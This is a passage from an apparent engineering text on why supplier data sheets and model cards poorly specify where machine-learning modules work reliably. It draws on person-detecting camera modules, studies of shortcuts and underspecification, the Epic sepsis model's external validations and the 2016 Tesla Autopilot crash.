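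The supplier could hardly state an operating domain for every use, because it doesn't know what its customers will ask. Text also has no obvious unit, like lux or metres, for stating a range. Many suppliers publish an acceptable use policy, which buyers can easily mistake for a statement of the operating domain. The policy lists what customers may and may not do with a model, but the model may still work badly for a permitted use.

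### A data sheet for ML sensors

The most thorough attempt to write a real data sheet for a learned module is for small cameras that detect people. In *Machine Learning Sensors*, Warden, Stewart and colleagues (2022) proposed selling the sensor and model as one sealed unit. Their imagined person detector has three pins: power, ground and a signal that goes high while somebody is present. One reason for sealing the unit is privacy, since the pictures never leave it. The other is that a model trained on pictures from one camera is often less accurate with a camera whose resolution, exposure or field of view differs, and engineers often choose the camera by price and availability. If the supplier chooses the camera instead, its data sheet can report measurements of the combination that customers will use.

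Researchers at Harvard and partners in industry then developed a full template and filled it in for two products. The template adds three groups of sections to those of an ordinary data sheet:

| Group | Contents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary hardware | Description, uses, diagrams, electrical and communication specifications, certifications |
| Connected device | A label on security and privacy |
| AI | A summary of the training data, the type of model, its error rates |
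| ML sensor | Environmental footprint, and performance of the whole device as conditions change |

The first product is the PA1, an open-source module built at Harvard from parts costing $14.51. The second is the Person Sensor, a commercial module from the company Useful Sensors.

| | PA1 | Person Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| What it detects | Whether a person is in view | Faces, with their positions |
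| Pictures for training and testing | 109,604 from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs | About 30,000, proprietary, with 300,000 labelled faces |
| Picture the model receives | 96 × 96 pixels | 192 × 144 pixels |
| Field of view | 87° | 110° |
| Main result | Miss rate 25.1%, false alarm rate 23.9% | Precision 91.8% |

The commercial module's higher figure, 91.8 percent, measures precision instead, which is the share of a detector's reports that are correct. If a detector reports 100 faces and 92 are real, it may have missed five others or five hundred. The data sheet includes a graph of precision against the share of faces found, from which a reader could estimate the miss rate. Despite its name, the module detects faces, so it may miss a warehouse worker who has turned away from the truck.

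For the last group of sections, the researchers mounted the modules 1.5 metres up a wall in a room with blackout curtains. About 39 volunteers stood at 1, 3 and 5 metres under three levels of light, averaging 208, 584 and 1,149 lux. At each position the team averaged ten readings per sensor, and it used three identical sensors to see how much units differ.

Distance affected the PA1's performance most, with a sharp fall between 3 and 5 metres. Its small image probably explains much of this. The earlier pixel formula, with an effective focal length of about 51 pixels, gives a person 1.8 metres tall a height of about 30 pixels at 3 metres and 18 at 5. At 12 metres, where the warehouse truck should first detect people, the same person is fewer than 8 pixels high.

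Light made little difference to either module. The researchers suspect this was because people stood out clearly from the background in their test room. A person in a dark jacket in front of a dark rack would be a harder test.

The PA1 did slightly better on men than on women, and its confidence score was about 20 percent lower for people with darker skin. The Person Sensor's score was about 10 percent lower. How many more people a module misses as a result depends on its threshold, the score above which it reports a person. The best threshold for the PA1 was about 0.52, so a 20 percent drop from 0.6 to 0.48 turns a detection into a miss, but a drop from 0.9 to 0.72 doesn't. The published percentages correspond to 38 volunteers, of whom 18 had light skin, 15 medium and 5 dark, and taking more readings of the same five people doesn't enlarge the sample. The result is a good reason to test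 for skin tone, but the sample is too small to give a good estimate of the effect.

The researchers list several limits of their work. They did not record what the volunteers wore, which they think may have affected the results considerably. Useful Sensors withheld details of its data, model and training, which the researchers accepted as a condition of working with a company. They could not compare the two modules directly because one finds faces, the other finds people, and their cameras differ. They also note that any data sheet depends on the honesty and accuracy of whoever writes it.

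Accuracy is a problem even here. The account of the experiment gives the distances as 1, 3 and 5 metres, while both data sheets give 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5 and then describe a drop "at distances 3-5 meters". The data sheets' figures are probably left over from an earlier plan, but a buyer who had only the data sheet might conclude that the PA1 had been tested at 7.5 metres.

### How much of the form suppliers fill in

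Few ML modules come with anything so detailed. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed the 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022, when fewer than half of the site's models had one. Their software searched each card for the usual sections:

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
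| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A card can include a section that lacks what a buyer needs. Only 26.9 percent of the evaluation sections reported results, so about 4 percent of all cards did. Most of these results were averages over a whole test set, not figures for separate groups or conditions. Among the 100 most downloaded models, nearly nine in ten of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is not meant for production.

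Later counts show a similar pattern. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an extraction tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. It found technical limitations for 16.7 percent of them and an assessment of safety risks for 9.8 percent. Almost every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The field for the model's domain, the closest field to an operating domain, was filled in for four models.

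The tool found no statements of intended use, which cannot be right. *Learning From the Best* (2026) notes that the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion has a section on intended use, and 12 of the 18 popular cards in the paper's sample cover intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's methods may affect which fields it finds, so the near-identical figures for limitations in 2022 and 2026 do not prove that nothing improved.

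Popular models have more documentation. Chae and colleagues found that 99.6 percent of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models in January 2026 had a card, and 75.2 percent had safety-specific content. But their search terms covered topics such as information security, weapons and bias, which have little to do with the conditions in which a model is accurate. Chae and colleagues also criticize warnings like "may generate harmful content" that come without a test procedure or an observed failure. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that over 90 percent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, while roughly 60 percent mentioned unsuitable uses.

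Suppliers seem to write down what they already know. Anyone who has trained a model knows its settings, but finding out where it fails takes further tests. Liang and colleagues report an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 models that had little or no documentation. Each card took 40 minutes on average, which is too little time to measure a miss rate at six distances. These counts also come largely from models that people can download for free, so a company that sells safety equipment may well document its products better, particularly where the law requires it.

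### A domain given as a list of names

*Enhancing Software Product Lines with Machine Learning Components* (Cobaleda, Carvajal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model card with fixed fields that suppliers complete and software can read. The card is meant for companies that build families of related programs from shared parts. Its "supported_domains" field names the areas in which the model has performed reliably. In the paper's example, a module that classifies customer reviews as positive or negative, the field lists "Movies", "Series", "Music" and "Products", and the card gives an accuracy of 91.3.

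An online shop that sells music can check that "Music" is on the list, but little else. It can't tell from the names whether the module works on reviews that are in Spanish, sarcastic or only three words long, and "Products" could include nearly anything a shop sells. The card gives one accuracy figure for all four names, without describing the test data or saying how many examples came from each area. The shop therefore couldn't tell if the module scored 95 percent on film reviews and 70 percent on music.

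In an example from the card's own warning, the model gives the sentence "This film was filmed in COUNTRY" a 0.89 probability of being positive if the country is France, but 0.08 if it is Afghanistan. The sentence is about a film, so the failure is well inside a supported domain. A buyer who compared the name of their domain with those on the card would have accepted the module for this input.

Cobaleda and colleagues also propose a more informative format, in which the supplier gives an accuracy for each context. Their example, a fraud detector, scores 0.95 on domestic payments during the week, 0.90 on domestic payments at weekends, and 0.88 and 0.75 on international ones. (The example gives the overall range as 0.88 to 0.95, which mistakenly excludes the 0.75.) A shop can estimate its overall accuracy by weighting these figures by its own mix of payments. If the four kinds make up 50, 20,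 20 and 10 percent of its payments, the expected accuracy is about 0.91. But accuracy is a poor measure for fraud. If one payment in a hundred is fraudulent, a detector that never reports anything is 99 percent accurate. The shop would do better to ask for the miss rate and false alarm rate in each context.

### Reading a data sheet for the warehouse

The warehouse buyer can work through any of these documents in the same way. The buyer first establishes what the module reports, since a face detector and a person detector are different products. Next, the buyer finds out which pictures, camera and threshold produced each performance figure, and whether the supplier tested the finished module or only the model. Then the buyer looks for a statement in the document that matches each row of the use domain.

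The PA1's data sheet is unusually complete, so it is a good one to practice reading. The PA1 is a hobby module, though, and unsuitable for controlling a pallet truck.

| Buyer's question | What the data sheet gives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will it run on 5 volts in an unheated hall? | 3.5–5.5 V, −20 to 85 °C | Answered |
| What does it send to the truck? | A confidence score from 0 to 255 | Answered |
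| Is it meant for light below 100 lux (20% of encounters)? | Stated range 100–10,000 lux | Answered: no |
| How often does it miss a person? | 25.1% | Only for the supplier's test photographs |
| Does it work from 100 to 500 lux? | Little change between 208 and 1,149 lux | Only for the test room |
| Does skin tone matter? | Confidence about 20% lower for darker skin | Only for the volunteers, five of them with dark skin |
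| Does it work at 6–12 m (60% of encounters)? | Marked drop between 3 and 5 m | Open, and unpromising |
| Does it work from 0.6 m above the floor? | Tests at 1.5 m | Open |
| Does it find people who crouch, lie down or are partly hidden? | Volunteers stood in front of it | Open |
| Do dark clothes, a dirty lens or a wet floor matter? | Nothing | Open |

The answered rows mostly concern hardware, for which the old kind of data sheet works as well as ever. The middle rows are the easiest to misread. A miss rate of 25.1 percent describes how the module performed on one collection of photographs. It is not a property of the module alone, in the way that 4 °C per watt is a property of the regulator's package. The buyer should copy such figures into the project's records and identify the test set beside each one.

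Sections that seem irrelevant are worth reading. According to the PA1's privacy information, the camera takes one picture per second. On the truck, that means one picture every 2 metres. If the module recognizes people only within 5 metres and the truck needs 3 metres to stop, the module has about one chance to recognize a person standing still in time for the truck to stop. The hardware table lists the camera's frame rate as 45 pictures per second, so a buyer who read only that table would expect dozens of chances.

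The open rows are questions for the supplier. The buyer asks for the miss rate in each band of distance, light and posture, the number of people and pictures behind each figure, and the camera height and lens used in the tests. The buyer should also ask which version of the model the figures refer to, since an update can make them obsolete. Some suppliers will refuse to share training pictures, as Useful Sensors did. A table of miss rates reveals far less, so if a supplier can't produce one, the most likely explanation is that it has never measured them.

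## Why a list of conditions does not settle where an ML module works

Comparing a supplier's list of conditions with the use domain row by row was enough for the voltage regulator, but it usually isn't enough for a learned module, because the miss rate can change several-fold while every listed condition stays within its range. This could happen with the warehouse buyer's camera even if the supplier answered all of the buyer's open questions and gave a miss rate for each band of light, distance and posture.

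### Easy and hard scenes in the same range

The earlier calculations for day and night weighted each error rate by how often its conditions occur. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, write this as

λ = Op1 × λ1 + Op2 × λ2 + … + Opm × λm

Here λ is the probability that the module gets the next input wrong, λ1 is that probability for the first kind of input, and Op1 is the share of the buyer's inputs of that kind. "Op" stands for operational profile, software engineers' term for how often each input occurs in use.

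In the day and night example, the buyer could correct for the mix because light was on the list. But suppose a camera misses 0.5 percent of people in front of a plain wall and 10 percent of people in front of shelves full of mixed goods, and its data sheet lists only light and distance. If a tenth of the scenes at the supplier's test site have shelves in the background, the supplier will print a miss rate of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45 percent. In a warehouse where four tenths of the scenes do, the miss rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.3 percent, about three times the printed figure, although every person is within the listed range of light and distance.

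The supplier could print a bound instead, as Texas Instruments does for its regulator. Here the bound would be 10 percent, because no mix of these two kinds of scene can push the average miss rate higher. But the supplier has to know every kind of scene to set a correct bound. If the camera also misses 40 percent of people in brown overalls in front of cardboard boxes, and nobody has tested that, the bound is wrong.

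Separate figures for known hard conditions help, but a miss rate on its own can still mislead. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, took an existing object detector and set its threshold on clear daytime pictures, with a limit of 20 percent on the share of objects it could miss. At night the same threshold missed 28 to 36 percent. Lower thresholds for the night pictures brought the misses back within the limit, at the cost of 43 to 117 false alarms per picture. A data sheet could truthfully promise a miss rate under 20 percent by day and night for this detector, and no truck could use it. (The detector had learned from everyday photographs, so one trained on night driving would probably do better.)

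### Conditions that nobody thought to list

An engineer who looks through the missed pictures may well notice that the shelves are the problem. Other causes are harder to find. A learning algorithm uses whatever features help it get the training examples right, including shortcuts, which are features that merely happen to accompany the right answer. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that used background snow as evidence of a bear.

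A model with a good average score may still rely on shortcuts. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that connect pictures with text. In one test, the models classified a car as a city type, such as a compact, or a country type, such as a pickup. The pictures are composites, so a pickup can appear on a city street beside a traffic light. The table gives three models' accuracy on ImageNet and on the combination of car, background and object that each handled worst.

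| Model | ImageNet | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-gopt-16-SigLIP2-384 | 85.0% | 73.6% |
| ViT-SO400M-14-SigLIP-384 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| ViT-bigG-14-worldwide-378 | 83.0% | 31.2% |

A buyer who looked only at ImageNet would consider the last two equivalent. With only two possible answers, 31.2 percent is worse than chance, which suggests that the surroundings often decided the answer.

Larger models were no better at this. When models differed only in size, the larger ones scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the worst combination, though the individual comparisons split almost evenly between gains and losses. Training data made more difference. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7 percent on the worst combination, compared with 54.1 percent for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues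 attribute this gap to filtering alone, which is probably too strong, because the two groups of models also differ in other ways.

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. JPEG compression, for example, leaves faint traces in a picture's pixels. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks learn to use these traces. They defined 22 compression settings, assigned one to each class of object in ImageNet, and made several training sets that varied in how many pictures had their class's setting. When the link between setting and class was strong, the trained network was less accurate on ordinary test pictures but more accurate on test pictures with the same link.

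A supplier's test can mislead buyers because the test set often contains the same accidental links as the training pictures, so a shortcut raises the score. The links in this experiment were artificial and mostly much stronger than natural ones, but natural ones exist. The team found that, in a large collection of captioned web pictures, football photographs tend to be taken with longer lenses than photographs of plots of land.

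Even the software that runs a model can affect its predictions. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) shows one abdominal CT image that received different predictions when two programs ran the same model. One image doesn't show how often this happens. Few buyers would think to add a row for this software, or for the compression setting of the video link.

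Suppliers can make their models less sensitive to such things. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that six large models from OpenAI and Meta were generally sensitive to common edits such as compression and brightness changes, and reduced this sensitivity with further training. Stojnić and colleagues found that randomly blurring, recolouring and greying the training pictures greatly reduced a network's sensitivity to both processing and the type of camera. Correcting a finished model for compression also made it less sensitive to traces the correction had not targeted, so a supplier may be able to remove some shortcuts without knowing about them. Finding shortcuts is harder, because most search methods look for groups of pictures on which a model does badly at a defined task, and *SPELUNKA* (2026) notes a gap in methods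 for cases with no such clear measure of performance.

### Between the tested points

The regulator's designer could calculate what would happen at untested temperatures, but no such calculation exists for a learned model. The National Academies point out that the model's safety depends on assuming a kind of smoothness, where an input between two training examples gets an answer between theirs. They add that this is inherently difficult for some learning algorithms.

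Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, describe a model that correctly confirms that a picture shows two monarch butterflies, then denies it when the picture is moved two pixels to the left. When they shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, in steps of four, GPT-4o gave a different answer for at least one shift on 19 percent of the pictures, and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 17 percent. Any single shift changed about 8 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 7 percent of Gemini's.

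The questions came from a deliberately difficult collection, but a smaller open model was about as unstable on three ordinary collections. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now several generations old, and current models may be more stable. Still, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found similar rates. Shifting or cropping changed the answer on about 16 to 17 percent of pictures.

Average accuracy can hide the effect of a condition. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested models that find buttons and other items on computer screens. Changing the screen's visual style affected whether the answer was right in 698 of 4,680 cases, or 14.9 percent. Of these answers, 378 became wrong and 320 became right, so overall accuracy barely changed. A supplier who compared only the two averages would conclude that style makes little difference.

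Estimating averages between tested points is fairly safe. If a camera misses 2 percent of people at 3 metres and 4 percent at 5 metres, its miss rate at 4 metres is probably about 3 percent, because the jumps in individual scenes tend to cancel out. But the buyer can't conclude that a camera that found a certain person at 3 and 5 metres will find the same person at 4. Movement helps the truck because each new picture differs slightly from the last and gives the camera another chance. A fixed camera watching a motionless person lacks this advantage because it gets almost the same picture every time.

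### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models can also pass the same test equally well and then behave differently in a new setting. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate the cause with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose the early records show growth of 0.2 per day. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 fits them, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. With the first pair, about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, less than 5 percent. The early records cannot tell the two apart.

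A neural network has millions of parameters, so many combinations of their values fit its training data about equally well. Accidents such as the random numbers used at the start of training determine which combination the network ends up with. The paper calls this underspecification.

To measure the effect, the team trained 50 copies of an image recognition network called ResNet-50 that differed only in those random numbers. They also made 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, that differed only in how the last stage of training began. They then tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures, degraded versions of them, and ObjectNet, a set of pictures of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

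| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores differed more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures barely predicted its score on pixelated ones.

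The same happened with ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. They differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. There were only 287 such pictures, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, and a small sample widens the spread by itself. The team's statistical check suggests that sample size doesn't explain all of the extra spread.

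A supplier can copy a trained model exactly, so buyers need not worry about variation between units, as they do with electronic parts. But if the supplier retrains the model, the new version can match every figure on the old data sheet and still do worse with a camera or in lighting that the supplier never tested.

Models have improved a lot since 2020. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 79.0 percent on ObjectNet for its largest model and 80.2 percent for a competitor; both score 88 to 89 percent on ImageNet. The test procedures differ from those of D'Amour and colleagues, but hardly enough to explain the rise from their 25.9 and 52.0 percent. However, the largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion parameters, far too many for a cheap camera. The smallest, with 21 million, scores 50.9 percent on ObjectNet, about twice as much as ResNet-50, a network of similar size, but it still gets almost half the pictures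 wrong. Higher averages also don't show whether retrained copies have become more alike.

### New things within the listed conditions

According to the National Academies, the training examples that serve as a learned component's specification can never be complete, because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. The PA1's picture is only 96 × 96 pixels, but with 256 shades of grey for each pixel, the number of possible pictures has more than 22,000 digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless noise, but nobody has a way to list the ones that aren't.

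European industry groups reached similar conclusions earlier. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists "specifiability" among the main obstacles to certifying learned components. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) says that a component's design should ideally start from a clear input domain, but that the environment is often too complex to reduce to one.

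The world also changes after the supplier collects the data. The National Academies call a setting an open world if new kinds of vehicle, object or disease will appear in it even while the system stays within its listed conditions. They consider warehouses more predictable than roads, but new things can appear in a warehouse too. If workers start wearing lifting frames strapped to their backs and legs, their outlines change, while the light, distance and posture stay in range. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs may catch some of these cases.

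The committee concludes that a learned component's validity depends on whether the training data varied in every important way, and that nobody can check this before the system is in use. To keep learning algorithms from neglecting rare cases, the committee wants developers to set a required accuracy for each scenario, collect data to reach it and verify the result. This would give buyers something much closer to the regulator's guaranteed limits, if the scenarios cover everything that matters.

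### What is an operating condition for free text?

An engineer listing the conditions in which a camera works can start with light and distance. The first item is harder to choose for a language model that accepts any text. Subject is one possibility, and there is evidence that it matters. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), five models got 57.4 percent of specialist questions wrong, compared with 34.0 percent of general ones. A supplier could publish an error rate for each subject.

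But texts on the same subject can differ in equally important ways. The same experiment removed from each question the thing it referred to, as if someone had asked when "it" opened without naming the museum. When the models answered, they were wrong 52 percent of the time, up from 39 percent. (They asked for clarification about a third of the time, so the share of all questions that ended in a wrong answer fell slightly.) Whether a question is complete often depends on what the writer had in mind, which no instrument can measure.

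The order of a text can affect a module's performance too. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) shuffled the material given to small open models. The score of one model, Qwen3-14B, fell from 98 to 65 percent on mathematics problems, but only from 98 to 95 percent on a task that tests its use of context. A list of permitted languages, lengths and subjects would not distinguish the shuffled problems from the originals. The supplier could add a rule against disordered text, but would have to specify how much disorder is too much for each task.

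The buyer also cannot count on a visible sign of trouble. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models incomplete descriptions of short programming tasks and had them write ten programs for each. For 50 to 73 percent of the tasks, depending on the model, all ten programs behaved the same in tests. They followed the same reading of the task, often the wrong one, so a buyer who compared them would find no disagreement.

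Some of the unpredictability comes from vague instructions, which the buyer can fix. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) had a Llama 3.1 model judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Given only a minimal instruction, the model averaged 84.8 percent, with a spread of 4.0 points across different wordings. Adding a few solved examples raised the average to 95.1 percent and cut the spread to 0.4 points.

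The strongest current models are far more capable than the small ones used in several of these experiments, so their error rates will differ. But even a low error rate doesn't show where a model stops working reliably. For a hospital that wants summaries of discharge letters, the most practical way to describe the domain may be to name the source of the text, such as letters from three named wards, written on one form and always sent to the model with the same instruction. The hospital can then take a sample of those letters and count the mistakes. The supplier has never seen the letters, so it can't put an error rate for them on the data sheet.

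### Where a data sheet is enough

Demanding a complete list of conditions from ML suppliers would be unfair, since no data sheet lists everything that could affect a part. Engineers can use ordinary parts safely because they know from physics and experience which omissions matter. A supplier can offer equally good assurance for some learned modules.

The clearest case is a small network with few inputs, each within a fixed range. Zhao and colleagues use the example of a network that assigns each point of a square to one of two classes. They divide the square into 62,500 cells (250 × 250), small enough that almost every cell should belong to a single class. They then estimate the error rate in each cell and add the results using the formula given earlier. For cells that contain no data, they treat the network's own majority answer as correct. This is a weakness, but a supplier who knows the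 right answers can avoid it.

The number of cells to sample grows quickly as inputs are added. At the same fineness, the six quantities that the Airbus Protect consortium listed for collision avoidance would give about 244 trillion cells. A mathematical proof can cover a whole range at once. Suppose part of a network calculates 2x − y and replaces any negative result with 0. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then 2x − y lies between −1 and 2, so the output always lies between 0 and 2. A program can calculate such limits layer by layer through a small network and obtain a bound as firm as the regulator's 4.75 to 5.25 volts. Engineers have a further advantage in collision avoidance, because they can check the networks against the tables of advice that the networks replace.

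This does not carry over to cameras that find people. The National Academies report that such methods do not scale to large networks, and that it isn't clear how to specify mathematically that a picture contains a car. A proof also covers only the network it was made for. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a program could prove that small changes to an input would not alter a network's answer. Among ten networks that differed only in their random starting numbers, the best and worst were 83 percentage points apart. A data sheet that relies on a proof must therefore identify the exact network.

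A supplier does not need a proof if the surroundings are closed. An example is a camera that checks bottle caps inside a light-tight box on a production line, with the same caps, lamp, lens, compression and software as in the supplier's tests. Any conditions that nobody thought to list do no harm, because they stay the same. The compression experiment supports this, since the networks with a shortcut did well as long as the link held. Selling the camera and the model as one sealed sensor also closes off part of the surroundings. The data sheet then remains valid until somebody changes the lamp or buys different caps.

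In the third case, the module's mistakes do little harm. Someone could use the PA1 to switch on a corridor light, even though it missed a quarter of the people in its supplier's test photographs. It takes a picture every second, so most people would trigger it within a few steps, and anyone left in the dark would notice and use the switch. An average from a roughly similar setting is good enough here, and the buyer would learn of a bad mismatch within days, with almost no harm done.

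Under a rule given by Taylor and colleagues, a buyer who would accept k false alarms to avoid one miss should act whenever the probability of a person is at least 1 / (1 + k). With k = 1, which might suit the corridor light, the threshold is 50 percent. The truck's builder needs a much lower threshold for the same output. With k = 99 it is 1 percent, so the truck's safety depends on how accurate the module's probabilities are for its most doubtful pictures.

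A data sheet is enough if someone can show that nothing important varies outside its list, either by proof or by controlling the surroundings, or if the consequences are minor when something does. As models become less sensitive to their surroundings, fewer unlisted conditions will be important, and more modules may qualify. The warehouse truck does not qualify yet. Its builder can fix the camera height, compression setting and software version, but the warehouse can't control what people wear and carry or where they stand, and one miss can kill somebody.

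## What happened when bought modules met new settings

Hospitals, a carmaker and police forces have used learned modules in settings that the supplier's figures did not cover. The four cases below are well documented, and they differ in how much a better data sheet could have helped. Sometimes the supplier left out a limit it could have stated, or stated a limit that people then exceeded. In other cases, nobody knew the limit until somebody tested the module where it was used.

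### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use Epic Systems' patient record software, which includes a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital, the software alerts the staff. Epic released the first version of the model in 2018, after developing and validating it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

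Epic's documents listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

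In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They reviewed about 38,500 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. It raised alerts on 18 percent of all patients (roughly 6,900), and only 12 percent of those (about 840) had sepsis. Only 7 percent of the sepsis cases were ones that the model caught and clinicians had missed.

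Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what each side counted as success. Singh explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it, and its inputs included antibiotic orders. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh criticized Epic for using a definition that matters little to hospitals or patients, but did not accuse it of miscalculating. The patients and the definitions both differed, so we can't tell from the two sets of figures how much of the drop each caused.

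Epic replied that the hospital should have tuned the threshold, and that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses on the wards better. A higher threshold would have cut false alarms but missed even more patients, and changing the threshold does not affect the AUC. Epic also pointed out that customers could look up the model's formula, inputs, accuracy measurements and training information.

Later tests found that the model also performed poorly at some other hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Among patients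 who had both sepsis and an alert, the median warning time was zero, because half of the alerts came after onset. The paper gives two counts, 550 and 1,126, for the patients whose alert came in the six hours before onset. By either count, at least 79 percent of the 5,433 patients with sepsis got no alert in that period. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the model's first version that found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

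Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. The company reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all made that adjustment (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the health systems, the team found the threshold at which the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases at each one.

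| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with alerts who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere, and this time Epic's own figures were close to what outsiders measured. The live alerts may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that define a sepsis case, which would slightly inflate the model's measured performance. But Michigan could not have learned from an AUC from Epic's three sites that its threshold should be less than half of Emory's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases.

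The last row of the table reflects a limit that Epic did state. The scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, the model caught 60 percent of the remaining 70 percent of sepsis cases, or about 42 percent of all cases. A hospital needs to know how fast its laboratory returns blood counts to tell how much this limit would affect it.

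By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

### The crash near Williston

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 miles per hour on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when a truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. Autopilot, Tesla's combination of cruise control and automatic steering, was on. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car did not detect the truck, gave no warning and did not brake. The driver didn't brake either, although he and the truck driver could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds.

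Mobileye, which supplied the image recognition for Autopilot, said afterwards that the automatic braking technology of the time was designed to prevent rear-end collisions, and that detection of vehicles turning across the car's path was planned for 2018. Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system* prints this statement and Tesla's reply that its own software had been able to brake for any obstacle since January 2016, if camera and radar agreed. Tesla said the car did not brake in this case because of the trailer's high white side and a radar echo like that of an overhead road sign.

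According to Tesla, the system could have coped if not for an unlucky combination of circumstances. The test evidence fits Mobileye's account better. The US road safety regulator tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track. The Tesla avoided a crash in most rear-end situations, but neither car responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. None of the companies the regulator asked had designed their braking for such collisions in cars up to model year 2016. The regulator concluded that Tesla's system had no defect.

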